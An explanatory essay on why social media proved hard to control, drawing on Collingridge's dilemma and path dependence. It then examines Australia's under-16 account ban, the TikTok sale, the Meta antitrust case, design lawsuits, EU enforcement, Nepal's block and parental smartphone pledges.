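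Braghieri and colleagues estimated Facebook's effect on students' mental health by comparing changes at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges still waiting for it. If, for example, the share of students reporting depression rose by three percentage points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect would be one point, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. They found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, and that more students said poor mental health had affected their academic work. They attribute this to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

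The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reported that students with an account were 7 per cent more likely to suffer from depression and 20 per cent more likely to suffer from anxiety. However, the study compared colleges, so its estimates apply to everyone on a campus with Facebook, including students who never joined. The percentages are also relative, so if 10 students in 100 would otherwise have been depressed, a 7 per cent increase would bring the number to 10.7.

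The study provides strong causal evidence, but it appeared in 2022 and describes Facebook's first two and a half years. News Feed arrived only at the end of that period, and the Like button and ranked feed came about three years later. College students are also older than the children most proposed age limits would cover. Nobody can repeat the study with the current product, because Facebook has already reached every college.

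Sceptics point to much smaller effects in surveys. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. That is a correlation of about 0.06, not much stronger than the one they found for eating potatoes. Haidt and others reply that this average mixes television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

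Surveys of this kind could overstate or understate the harm from social media. Some teenagers may spend more time online because they are already unhappy, which would make social media look more harmful than it is. But an app could also make every pupil in a school slightly lonelier, even those without an account, because their friends now spend the lunch break on their phones. Comparing users with non-users at that school would then show no difference, and the survey would miss the harm.

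Experiments that pay people to leave a platform avoid the first difficulty but not the second, because everyone else stays. In results released in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 adult users of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 American election. People who left for six weeks felt better than those who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. If 100 people were ranked by how good they felt, a gain of that size would move someone in the middle up about two places.

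In 2025, more than 120 researchers with differing views tried to establish what they agreed on. Over nine in ten accepted that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use of phones and social media goes together with problems such as poor attention. They called the evidence on age limits and school phone bans preliminary.

There is good evidence that early Facebook did some harm to students, and the average adult seems to gain a little from a few weeks away. A legislator considering an age limit most needs to know what would happen if a whole class of 13-year-olds left, and the evidence on that is much thinner.

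Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Platforms constantly run experiments on their users, and outsiders rarely see the results. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Genus and Stirling describe a similar, older case, in which one leading scientist's findings in the 1930s led to a mistaken safe limit for lead exposure. Collingridge blamed such errors partly on unequal funding and rules that keep important facts secret.

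### Why control slips away

Even if researchers had settled the question by 2010, governments would have struggled to act on the answer. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) contrasts politics with markets, where people can often escape a bad arrangement on their own. Someone with an annoying boss can look for another job, and an inventor with a better product needs only a backer. But a law binds even people who dislike it, and changing it means persuading many others to act at the same time, each of whom has reason to hold back if the campaign looks likely to fail.

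Laws also have increasing returns. People learn the rules, sign contracts that rely on them and train for jobs that exist because of them, so replacing a rule becomes harder each year. American internet companies, for example, have built their businesses around Section 230 since 1996.

Pierson thinks politics is worse than markets at correcting mistakes. An inefficient firm loses customers to its rivals, but a legislature that passes a poor rule faces no such competition. Voters cannot easily tell which of hundreds of decisions caused a problem, and the next election usually comes before the benefits of a reform. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system, because he saw them as "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Children who might benefit from a rule about social media feeds cannot vote,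 though their parents can.

Legislators may also make rules hard to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to take office some day. Many political systems have several veto points, where one body can block a change. An American federal bill usually has to get through a committee and a full vote in each chamber, then the president, and often a court challenge. If each of these six had an independent four-in-five chance of letting the bill through, it would pass all six only 26 per cent of the time. Supporters who tried again every year would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding within five years. With these invented odds, a measure that each body would probably approve is more likely to pass late than to fail. Veto points also stop foolish laws, which is a good reason to have some.

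An organised industry benefits most from this arrangement, since it needs to win at only one of the six. Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, less than it took in as revenue every hour and a half. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, explains that industries usually organise before their critics because the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and widely spread. By the time regulators start work, people whose income depends on the product are already defending it.

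Public bodies can come to depend on the product too. Politicians campaign on social media, and agencies use it to warn people about floods or late trains. In April 2023 New York's transport authority stopped posting service alerts on Twitter after the company planned to charge for automated posting, reportedly about $50,000 a month. Twitter exempted public services within days, and the alerts returned. The authority could leave because it had its own website and apps. A small town whose residents look for news only on Facebook would find it harder to leave.

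The historian Thomas Hughes described a related process among the people who build and run large technical systems. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he thought that both social pressures and technical possibilities shaped the course of technology. But he argued that a system gains "technological momentum" as it grows. An airline industry needs airports, trained pilots and ways of sharing airspace, and once these are in place, the people who run it tend to continue in the same direction.

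*Momentum* adds that early technical choices shape an organisation's culture, so its staff stop exploring alternatives. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes said that many of General Motors' inventors were making minor adjustments to a technology that already had a set course. A platform's users stay because of lock-in, and momentum leads its builders to keep improving the same kind of product. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on the feed has little reason to ask whether people need one.

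One advantage governments have over markets is that they can tell everybody to change at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, which he calls modest because each switch cost little and the main difficulty was coordinating the timing. Advertising-funded feeds are harder to change because the companies would lose money even if they all gave them up on the same day.

### Making mistakes cheap

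Collingridge thought that people could not foresee the effects of a technology, so he advised them to prefer options whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. Croy calls this corrigibility. In practice, it means keeping several options open, favouring small units over a few large ones, avoiding high fixed costs and continuing to look for mistakes after the technology is in use. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is expensive, because a system of many small units may lose economies of scale.

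David Collingridge learned to distrust inflexible technologies from cases such as nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Facebook in 2006 showed almost none of these signs, since its engineers could change the site in an afternoon. It became hard to change because of its users, advertisers and revenue, so his general advice to be wary of inflexible technologies fits social media better than his list of warning signs.

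The table applies Collingridge's advice to decisions that Facebook had recently made or was about to make at the end of 2006.

| Decision | A cheap way to find mistakes | A way to keep correction cheap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration to everyone | Open one region at a time and survey young people in each | Pause before opening the next region | Slower growth while Myspace was ahead |
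| Introduce News Feed | Leave some colleges without it for a year | Let each user switch it off | A less useful feed if many people do |
| Rely on advertising | Sell a version without advertisements in a few places | Build up a second source of income | Less revenue, and fewer users where there is a fee |

The monitoring would have been cheap. Two randomly chosen groups of about 1,600 people each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, a tenth of a standard deviation. Comparing whole colleges would take more people, because colleges differ in many other ways. But the data Braghieri and colleagues used already covered the years when Facebook was spreading, so somebody could have looked for the harm more than a decade before their study.

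Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to control, since rivals concentrate on getting ahead along one path and stop considering others. If Facebook had waited a year at each step, it would have had to pay for the surveys and might also have lost its place to another network. A rule for all networks would have removed the danger of being replaced, but legislators in 2006 had no evidence of harm to justify one. They could perhaps have passed a much weaker rule, requiring companies to introduce major changes in stages and give researchers access to the results. To do so, they would have needed to accept only that nobody yet knew the effects.

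### Is the dilemma overstated?

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, including his remedies. They do not think he exaggerated the dilemma, but Parson argues that experience since the 1970s shows it to be "not as disabling as its starkest formulations would suggest". Regulators can often anticipate the harm from a new kind of engine, for example, because they already know the pollutants it emits. Regulators usually lag at first and then catch up, as they did with polluting cars. Where accidents are rare and hard to predict, as in civil aviation, engineers build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone objects to strict controls.

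These successes give only limited reason for optimism about social media. Parson puts the effects of smartphones and social media on adolescents among the hard cases, because they depend on how people respond to the product and to each other. He also says that catching up counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. A new age limit cannot help someone who was 13 in 2012 and is now about 27.

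Croy objects to the remedy because making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who cannot foresee the mistakes cannot know how much to spend on preparing for them. A developer who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer a flexible design to any other. But Croy thinks that people are rarely so ignorant, and that the effects of electric cars were far easier to predict in 1990 than those of cars were in 1908. He would therefore develop a variety of designs, some of them easy to correct, and narrow the choice as knowledge improves. Croy is right that nobody in 2006 could have calculated the best amount of caution, but a survey or an off switch costs so little that a company could justify it without that calculation.

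Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, worry that people who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies. Early control can delay a technology's benefits. Hughes told *American Heritage* that for many years the British protected their local governments by rejecting large electricity systems that crossed local boundaries. A law of 1882 discouraged investors by letting local authorities buy out private electricity companies after 21 years. Parliament doubled the period to 42 years in 1888, but Britain started building a national grid only after another law in 1926. Hughes concluded from such episodes that people can tame technology, but households that waited decades for cheap electricity might have preferred less control.

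Early rules can also become entrenched, for the reasons Pierson gives. The age threshold of 13 that Congress set in 1998 still applies. Rules can also fail to stop what they are meant to stop. Parson notes that clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research were easy for researchers to avoid as their methods advanced.

He proposes regulating earlier, with rules that are easy to tighten, loosen or redirect, and giving expert agencies more power to change them. He admits that this would move some authority from elected bodies to technical ones. An expiry date would keep the decision with legislators, but it would give companies a reason to wait for the rule to lapse instead of redesigning their products. Durable rules have an advantage here, because people will invest in complying with a rule they expect to last.

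Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge does not say how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give weaker groups real influence. He wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Before a technology spreads, those vetoes would slow it down and give people time to find mistakes. Once it is established, its makers would also hold a veto and could use it to block corrections.

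## What happened when governments tried to change social media?

Governments have tried to change social media by acting on accounts, ownership, company structure, product design and access. The table compares six attempts. This section covers Australia's attempt in the most detail because researchers surveyed children before and after it began.

| What the government acted on | Who had to comply | Who could resist | What changed for users |
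|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts: Australia's under-16 law, 2025 | Large platforms | Platforms, through weak checks; children, with a false age | Fewer children have accounts, but most still use the platforms |
| Ownership: US law on TikTok, 2024 | TikTok's owner, app stores and hosting firms | The owner, in court; the president, by not enforcing the law | New owners for much the same app |
| Company structure: US case against Meta, 2020 | Meta, if it had lost | Meta, in court | Nothing |
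| Design, through juries: US trials, 2026 | Meta and YouTube | Both companies, on appeal | Damages, but no immediate redesign |
| Design, through a regulator: EU cases since 2023 | The largest platforms | The platforms, by contesting each finding | TikTok withdrew a rewards scheme; the main feeds look much the same |
| Access: Nepal's block, 2025 | Internet providers | Users, in the streets | They lost 26 platforms for about four days |

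### How Australia's law works

Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers the law to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. WhatsApp and online games are exempt. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf, and neither children nor parents face a penalty. Children can still watch YouTube without logging in.

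The law lets platforms choose how to check ages, but eSafety told them that asking for a date of birth would not be enough. Platforms have estimated ages from selfies, checked identity documents and looked for clues in users' language and login times.

The maximum fine was at first A$49.5 million, or about US$35 million. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double this to A$99 million and to let the regulator demand evidence from platforms and from the firms that check ages for them (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). Meta takes in A$99 million in about two and a half hours, so a single fine would hardly hurt it, though repeated fines and bad publicity might.

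### What the surveys found

*Early days, early insights* (2026), a study by the regulator eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the law began and again in March and April 2026. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped to design and review it.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
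| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents of users who did not know their child used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the law but not afterwards. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and the other three had stopped. Another five children had gained an account. Most children reported little change in their wellbeing, and 65 per cent thought the law had not affected them.

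Some of the 81.5 per cent who still used a platform were not evading the law. Nearly three-quarters of the children had watched YouTube, but fewer than a quarter had an account there. The survey also had no comparison group of children not covered by the law. Use rises with age, and the children were a few months older when surveyed again, so the law may have reduced use by slightly more than the survey measured.

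In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) at the University of Newcastle tried to solve the comparison problem by following 408 adolescents and comparing those just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be similar except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law works. They found no clear jump. But the main comparison of daily use included 49 people under 16 and 38 over 16, and its margin of error was more than 80 percentage points in either direction, too wide to distinguish a large effect from none.

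Their simpler figures are consistent with a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. It barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used a restricted platform.

Even a larger study of this kind could miss the effect that matters most here. A girl of 15 and a friend who has just turned 16 often belong to the same group of friends. If the law led the whole group to use Instagram less, comparing the two would show no effect.

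Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), some of whom also ran the trap experiment with students, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April for *Why Bans Fail*. In the past week, 63.8 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform, against 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older group, these figures suggest that 27 per cent had complied. The older group may be a poor comparison, since use rises with age. Using American 14- and 15-year-olds instead gives an estimate of 35 per cent. "Complying" here means not using the platforms at all, which is more than the law requires.

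The newest results are worse for the law. IT之家's *澳大利亚全球首创青少年社媒禁令上路一周年，却仍能被假生日绕过* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that compliance in the Chicago research had fallen to 6 per cent by mid-2026. In another study, 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created at least one account, although 57 had lost one. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) adds that their daily use was similar to a different group's in February 2024.

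### Millions of closed accounts

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and the total is a poor measure of how many children left the platforms.

Meta reported removing 1,536,000 accounts in the law's first year, 1,059,000 on Instagram and 477,000 on Facebook (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). The total had more than doubled since the end of June, according to 柳's *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？* (2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, said that platforms had become more willing to remove accounts since the maximum fine went up. The timing is consistent with her claim, but no published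 survey yet covers the months when Meta removed most of the accounts.

Most children who kept an account did so easily. When eSafety asked 357 of them how, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Thirty-seven per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 per cent said that an age check had got their age wrong. Eleven per cent had help from a parent. Only 7 per cent had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a phone appear to be in another country.

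In the Newcastle study, between 9 and 29 per cent of under-16s, depending on age, had used someone else's account, and 15 to 19 per cent had used a fake one. A few weeks before turning 13, a boy named Henry told Reuters he had recently joined Facebook by entering a birth date that made him 21.

The regulator, eSafety, criticised the platforms as early as March. Some had let children repeat the same age check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The regulator raised concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. Bloomberg reported in October that the government planned to sue their owners, according to Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026).

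Platforms have little commercial reason to check users' ages strictly, because each child they remove may go to a rival that checks less strictly. An industry-wide rule is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if the regulator enforces it on all platforms at about the same time.

### Could a fall this small loosen the trap?

Children who use social media only because their friends do need those friends to leave too, so the law's success may depend on how many go. Bursztyn and colleagues asked a second sample of 328 teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves. Those aged 14 and 15 said 68 per cent on average, but thought that about 30 per cent were complying, close to the researchers' own estimate of 27 per cent.

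The 68 per cent average is not a tipping point. As in Granovetter's model of riots, the average matters less than whether the share of people whose threshold has been met is at least as large as the share already taking part. In this sample it was smaller at almost every level of participation, and the two shares matched only at about 15 per cent.

Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by asking those who complied whether they would continue if only a third of their peers complied. About 42 per cent said they would stop, which would reduce compliance from 27 per cent to about 16 per cent. The later figure was 6 per cent, so the prediction of a fall was correct but underestimated its size.

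If these answers are accurate, the effect of even much stronger enforcement would not last once it stopped. Suppose the government got 80 per cent of teenagers off the platforms for a month and then stopped enforcing the law. Fewer than 80 per cent would be content to stay off, so some would return and others would follow them. This is consistent with the trap experiment, in which the average TikTok user would still have wanted money to leave when others were also asked to go. Keeping teenagers off would therefore mean removing accounts year after year.

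Status also discourages compliance. Of the respondents, 44 per cent thought teenagers who complied were less popular than the others, and only 5 per cent thought they were more popular. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who believed none of their close friends were on the platforms, 15 per cent had used one in the past week, compared with 86 per cent of those who thought all five of their closest friends were. This does not prove that friends cause the use, since people also choose friends like themselves.

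The threshold estimates have weaknesses. They come from a fairly small number of 14- and 15-year-olds answering a hypothetical question, and thresholds can change. Two of the researchers, Leonardo Bursztyn and Angela Duckworth, also hold shares in Nomo, the company that organises time offline.

The regulator's survey gives some reason for hope. Children's use fell by about four percentage points, but the share who thought that most children their age used social media fell by 11, and the share who thought that non-users missed out fell by seven. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. If children expect to miss less, it is easier for them to leave. More children also sent messages every day, and they can invite each other to a party in a group chat as easily as on Instagram. But people tend to correct beliefs that have changed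 more than behaviour has, and if compliance really did fall to 6 per cent, children will have noticed that few others complied.

So the early fall was probably too small to free users from the trap by itself. A law that reliably closed accounts would depend less on thresholds, because a 14-year-old who could not get in would not have to be persuaded to stay out. Barnes and colleagues offer some evidence that age checks can work, pointing out that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30 to 50 per cent after checks began. But people rarely visit such sites because their friends are there, so they have less reason than social media users to get around the checks.

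School classes make enforcement harder because they mix students above and below the age limit. In Australia, 15-year-olds reported that nearly four in ten of their classmates were already 16 or older and could use the platforms openly. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest setting the limit by school year, which would treat most classmates alike. They also propose caps on time, paying teenagers to stay off, and campaigns that make staying off respectable. Under-16s would like time caps, since 72 per cent preferred an app with built-in limits to a ban.

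In an American survey in February 2026, 72.5 per cent of parents wanted their child to live in a world without social media, but only 32 per cent of teenagers wanted this for themselves. The ban therefore does not help most teenagers do something they want but cannot do alone. Parents and legislators may still be right to impose it, as they are with alcohol, but the reason has to be that it protects teenagers.

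### Patience, privacy and speech

Wells told Reuters that the law was always about changing the culture, which takes time. The government has compared it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Few people would call a drinking age a failure because some 17-year-olds drink. But a shopkeeper can refuse to sell a child alcohol, whereas only the company that runs a website can turn a child away from it.

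A better argument is that children who are now eight or nine have no accounts to lose, and if most of their class reaches 13 without one, they may never feel left out. Testing this will take years. About two in three parents supported the law before it began and three months later. The regulator is due to survey families again at 12 and 24 months, and the government must review the law. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that the important results are sleep, mental health and exposure to harmful material, and that it is too early to call the policy a failure.

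The AVP Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that platforms hardly used age checks, so nobody has tested the law properly. The association represents companies that sell such checks, but children's answers to eSafety support its description of what happened. But a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues suggests that teenagers already know how few of their peers comply, so waiting for the news to spread will not help.

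Other critics doubt the evidence behind the law. *Debate* points out that most studies have measured how long young people spend online and paid little attention to what they do there.

Stricter checks would make the law more effective and more intrusive. A platform cannot find out which users are under 16 without also checking many older users, so adults have to show their faces or documents too. The law bars platforms from accepting only government identity documents, and requires them to destroy information collected for age checks after using it. But companies sometimes fail to protect such data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

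Selfie checks are less risky but easier to fool. In one survey reported by Reuters, only a third of under-16s had been through a selfie check, and half of those had wrongly passed. A stricter setting would catch more children but also lock out more adults with young faces.

The objection about speech concerns what children say as well as what they see. Two 15-year-olds backed by a campaign group challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing that it burdens the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit brought a separate challenge on the same ground. A 16-year-old will be able to vote two years later, and may want to argue about politics before then. The law also ended some harmless hobbies. Oscar, a 14-year-old in Sydney, posted videos of his fishing trips until YouTube closed his channel, while Henry, who lied about his age, has lost nothing. Oscar's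 mother had supported the law but has begun to doubt it.

By the Australian government's count, about 60 countries have since taken legislative steps to restrict young people's use of social media. In June 2026, Britain announced plans for an age limit of 16, before there was good evidence on the effects of Australia's limit.

### Changing TikTok's owner

The American law on TikTok targeted the app's ownership, not its feed or its users' accounts. Congress passed it in April 2024 with large majorities because members feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it did not sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok running after that date would owe up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for its 170 million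 American users.

In March 2024 ByteDance used TikTok to prompt users to call their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed congressional offices. The company then sued, arguing that the law violated free speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it two days before the deadline.

The law had now passed every veto point, but enforcement still depended on the president. Donald Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 and had since used it to campaign. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. His orders delayed enforcement for a year, and in August 2025 the White House opened its own TikTok account. Users and small businesses would have lost a great deal if the app had closed, but Congress had considered that argument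 for delay and rejected it.

In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit of 20. The joint venture promised to retrain the recommendation software on American data. That may reduce the risk that worried Congress, although ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping business. Users still had the same kind of product with the same friends and creators on it, so the sale did not change what people would miss by staying off TikTok.

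### Breaking up Meta

In December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and agreed in 2014 to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion, and the regulator had let both purchases go ahead. The trial took place in spring 2025.

The judge, James Boasberg, held that the regulator had to prove that Meta had a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one in 2012. By the time he ruled, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts from people they did not know, which helps explain why Boasberg accepted TikTok and YouTube as substitutes and ruled for Meta.

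This closely fits Collingridge's dilemma. Instagram had about 30 million users and no revenue when Facebook bought it, so stopping the sale would have been easy but proving harm would have been nearly impossible. Thirteen years later there was plenty of evidence about Meta, but the market had changed.

Nothing changed for users, and perhaps little would have changed even if the regulator had won. Two separate companies might have competed on privacy, but both would have depended on advertising, and a teenager's friends would still have been on Instagram.

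### Design in front of a jury

Section 230 protects American platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so lawyers for injured users sued over features the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications that prompt people to return.

The first such case to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70 per cent. The same week a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and set penalties of $375 million. The companies denied wrongdoing and said they would appeal.

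An appeal court could still decide that an endless feed cannot be separated from the posts in it, which would make Section 230 a possible defense again. It is also fair to question whether social media caused the harm, because a jury hears about one person, who may have had other reasons to be unhappy, and researchers still disagree about the average effect of social media.

The Los Angeles award compensates one user and does not require the companies to redesign anything. It matters because thousands of similar claims are behind it. A thousand awards of $6 million would come to $6 billion, roughly what Meta takes in every nine days. The companies could afford that, but they might find it cheaper to change the features. K.G.M. did not need majority support to sue, but her case, which concerned her childhood, did not reach a jury until she was an adult.

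### Design and the European regulator

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms before anyone sues. The largest must assess and reduce the risks their products create and offer at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. They may not design screens that manipulate people's choices. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum is more than $10 billion, compared with A$99 million in Australia.

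Two European Commission cases against TikTok show how much a feature's age matters when regulators try to change it. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case within weeks and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok withdrew it, and that August made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU. An earlier case, opened in February 2024, covered TikTok's main design. The Commission took until February 2026 to reach a preliminary finding that the endless feed, automatic play, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law, and TikTok rejected the finding. The rewards scheme had few users and brought in little revenue, whereas TikTok's business depends on the endless feed.

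In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. Digital rights campaigners had complained that the apps offered this choice but then switched people back to the ranked feed. The change is modest, but people who want a different feed can use it without persuading their friends to do anything.

Resistance also came from outside Europe. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts it had verified. American officials called European rules censorship, and that month they barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the United States. The blue-tick finding did not require X to remove any posts. The worry about censorship is more serious where the Act makes platforms reduce vaguely defined risks,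 because deleting lawful posts may be the easiest way to do that.

### Nepal's block

Nepal's government told social media companies to register with the state, name a local contact and handle complaints. Several ignored it, and on 4 September 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. TikTok, which Nepal had banned in 2023 and allowed back in 2024, had registered and stayed online.

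Nepal, a country of 30 million people, has little power over a company the size of Meta, so there was a case for a strong sanction. But the sanction, which internet providers carried out, harmed users. Millions of Nepalis work abroad, and their families call them on WhatsApp and Messenger. Journalists and civil-liberties groups also saw the registration rules as a way to silence critics.

The government imposed the block while young people were sharing videos that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with ordinary Nepali life. On 8 September they marched against corruption and the block, and police opened fire. Nineteen people died that day. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. More than 70 people died in all.

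The block set off the protests, but anger about corruption and unemployment was much older, so a similar order elsewhere would not necessarily bring down a government. It removed the platforms for nearly everyone at once, as a student who feels trapped on social media might want, but most Nepalis had not wanted this and had nothing to replace the platforms with. Within days, thousands of protesters were using Discord, one of the 26 platforms that had been blocked, to debate who should lead the country. Their preferred candidate, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister on 12 September.

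## Can schools, families and groups of users coordinate where individuals cannot?

Nepal's government imposed its block on a whole country, but much smaller groups have voluntarily tried to give up phones or a platform together. Parents have signed pledges to delay giving their children smartphones, schools have locked phones away for the day, and some Twitter users tried to move to other platforms along with the people they followed.

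### A class of 25 families

Suppose 25 families have children in the same class, and each would like to delay buying a smartphone as long as at least ten other families do. A family gets 3 points if it waits and at least ten others do too, loses 5 if it waits and fewer than ten do, because its child is left out, and gets nothing if it buys the phone. If *p* is the chance that at least ten others will wait, waiting is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, on average. A family should wait only if it puts that chance above 62.5 per cent. If every family puts it at 50 per cent, all 25 buy phones, even though each would have preferred to wait with the others.

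Now one parent circulates an assurance contract that takes effect once 11 families have signed, so every signer is joined by at least ten others. If fewer sign, the contract lapses and they buy phones as before. The expected value of signing is 3*p*, where *p* is the chance that the contract takes effect, so it is positive even if that chance is one in a hundred. The contract removes the risk of going first without changing what the families want.

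The organiser has to choose carefully how many families must sign before the contract takes effect. Suppose that 11 families will wait if at least ten others do, eight will wait if at least 15 others do, and six will never wait. A threshold of 11 suits the first group, but the eight may not sign for fear of ending up with too few companions. A threshold of 16 is safe for all 19. But if four of the eight miss the email, only 15 families sign and the contract fails, although the first 11 would have waited as a group. The organiser could avoid this by asking each family for its own number, then binding the largest group that is big enough for every family in it.

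No version of the contract helps when a family wants its own child to have a phone while the other children go without. This is a collective action problem that needs a penalty. The problem is probably mild with phones, because a phone is less fun when none of a child's classmates has one.

### Pledges in practice

The American campaign Wait Until 8th uses something close to this contract. Parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The pledge takes effect once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, and the campaign then emails them one another's names. It had collected more than 130,000 pledges by December 2025, which covers well under one per cent of American schoolchildren.

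In Britain, the Smartphone Free Childhood pact asks parents to hold off on smartphones until 14 and social media until 16. The pact has no minimum number of signatures, but parents can see how many others in their child's class and school have signed, so it works by making families' intentions common knowledge. By early 2026, more than 165,000 parents at over 15,600 schools had signed, according to *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026). That is only about 11 parents per school, and their children may be in different years. At the median school with any signatures, 2 per cent of families had signed. Only 372 of England's roughly 16,700 state primary schools had reached 20 per cent.

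Pledge signatures cluster where someone works to collect them. The Record North Shore's *Wait Until 8th pledge has surged among local parents* reports that the number of families who had signed in Wilmette, Illinois, rose from about 100 to 550 in a year. One supporter there was pleased to find, once she raised the subject, that most parents agreed with her. An organiser in Fairfield, Connecticut, exchanged emails with other parents for some time before she signed and told everyone. "I think our community was waiting for some people to go first," she says in Wait Until 8th's *How can you rally other families to delay the smartphone with you?* Many attempts never get that far. Veramendi notes that campaigns can stall when other parents feel that the organiser is judging them.

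The most striking success is Cunningham Hill Junior School in St Albans, north of London. The share of its final-year pupils who owned a smartphone fell from 75 to 12 per cent within a year and then to 3 per cent, compared with 73 per cent nationally. Only about 38 per cent of families had registered, so many parents who had not registered must also have delayed giving their child a smartphone. However, Cunningham Hill is famous because it succeeded, and almost nobody registered at other schools in the same city.

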